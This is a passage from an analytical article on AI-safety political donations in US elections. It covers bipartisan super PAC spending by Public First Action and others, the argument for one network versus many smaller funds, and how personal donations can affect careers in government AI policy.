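That is close to an objection from the left. In a comment under Transformer's article, a commenter from the blog One Thousand Means says that Public First funds "MAGA conservatives" with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republican challengers, and that its spending in contentious Democratic primaries alienates possible allies on the left. If the first point is true, the spending buys goodwill without adding any advocates, and left-wing voters could fairly conclude that the network's principles are for sale. However, the comment doesn't name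 any candidates, and a Republican who has promised nothing in public may have made commitments in private.

Public First Action could settle much of this by publishing candidates' answers to the AI questionnaire it sent in February. Voters could then see what each Republican had agreed to. Some candidates would probably refuse to answer if their answers would be made public, and the network would have to drop them or admit it was backing them for other reasons.

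Whether giving to both parties makes a donor look fair-minded is still a matter of judgment, but Leading the Future's record gives some reason for doubt. It told Curi that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore a broad coalition. Its opponents called it right-wing money even though it had supported more than 15 Democrats as well as more than 25 Republicans.

Some donors do seem to choose candidates without much regard to party. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risk seriously, because he feared that industry money would silence them. Anthropic also has a more conventional PAC, called AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that it gives to both parties and is funded by voluntary contributions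 from employees, each of whom can give up to $5,000 a year. Its donors are public and its sums are small, so it avoids the worst problems of a super PAC. But many large corporations have similar PACs to protect their business, so having one makes Anthropic look more like them.

### One big network or many small ones?

Leicht thinks the safety side's main mistake is relying on too few groups. Many AI company employees will soon become very rich as their companies go public, and Leicht expects some of them to look for political causes. If they all give to the same network, opponents can single it out, raise money against it and outmaneuver it with a fraction of its budget. Leicht's example is the Bores race, in which the safety side spent about $19 million and still lost to the candidate favored from the start.

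Leicht would prefer many funds with different politics, from hawkish on national security to left-wing populist. A conservative candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing candidate might want to talk about catastrophe but avoid anyone with ties to an AI company. If safety money went to every party and faction, none would gain by leading a backlash against it.

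Supporters of concentrating spending argue that campaigns need discipline. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think Democrats can't win without support from unions, child safety groups and the public. They therefore think donors should accept that alliance and put all their money behind one strategy.

Leicht replies that extra money soon stops helping. A network first has to give politicians a message they can use and enough support to stick with it, which is fairly cheap. Further money goes into winning elections, where even $19 million may not be enough. Leicht would therefore win over politicians of every kind before spending heavily to elect a few. The argument is sensible, but it rests mainly on one primary, and nobody knows how Bores would have done with $5 million.

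Having many funds also creates a credibility problem, because outsiders may not believe that the funds are separate. Campaign Legal Center already groups Anthropic and OpenAI as "Big AI," even though money from their circles went to opposing networks. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter whose group Humans First wants careful regulation of AI, was, perhaps unknowingly, the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started. The question alone could damage a group whose value lies in being conservative. If ten new funds share the same donors, reporters will find out, and the funds will look like a disguise. Leicht's plan therefore works only if the funds really disagree, and public donor lists would be the best proof that they do.

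Separate funds can also undo one another's work. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, and its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that AI was an important place for Democrats to be "stepping into — boldly." Public First needs Republicans to feel welcome on the same issue. Some Democrats also objected to Guardrails Alliance, warning that opposing Democratic incumbents could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate. Someone in a single network can decide not to run an ad, but when there are twenty separate funds, the least careful one may do the most to shape the movement's reputation.

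### What a personal donation can cost

Gifts to candidates and PACs are public, and anyone can look up a donor by name. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide for people who work on AI safety, draws on conversations with experts and people with direct experience of government hiring. The clearest risk is to political appointees, who fill about 4,000 federal posts and have to show loyalty to the president. In one story, someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* passes on similar accounts of people whose gifts of less than $10 ruled them out of AI policy jobs.

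The risk is much smaller in the civil service, which employs about 2.4 million people and can't legally screen them by party. The guide estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes such a job about 20% harder to get, and says donations hardly matter for technical posts below the leadership. These are one person's estimates from conversations, and stories about lost jobs spread more easily than stories about donations that nobody noticed.

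Giving to both parties doesn't solve the problem. According to the guide, a donor trying to make up for past gifts to the wrong party might need to give about five times as much to the other one and convincingly explain their change of mind. Hiring officials who test for loyalty aren't typical of the public, but their reaction suggests that donations to both parties don't necessarily cancel out.

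The guide is more reassuring about reputation. Its author knows of no case in which someone's donations changed the public's view of the organization they ran, except where the organization worked directly with the government. The guide advises anyone who wants to be a nonpartisan public intellectual to give nothing. It favors giving for most other technical researchers, on the grounds that the government is likely to need only one to five very senior AI safety experts in such roles, and that even 40 would be about 5% of those qualified. A rule that every researcher should abstain would therefore keep far more people eligible for these roles than the government needs.

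The few donors who want a government job to remain an option can keep their names off the public record by giving to Public First Action instead of to a candidate. The network's super PACs then receive more money from people whom voters can't identify.
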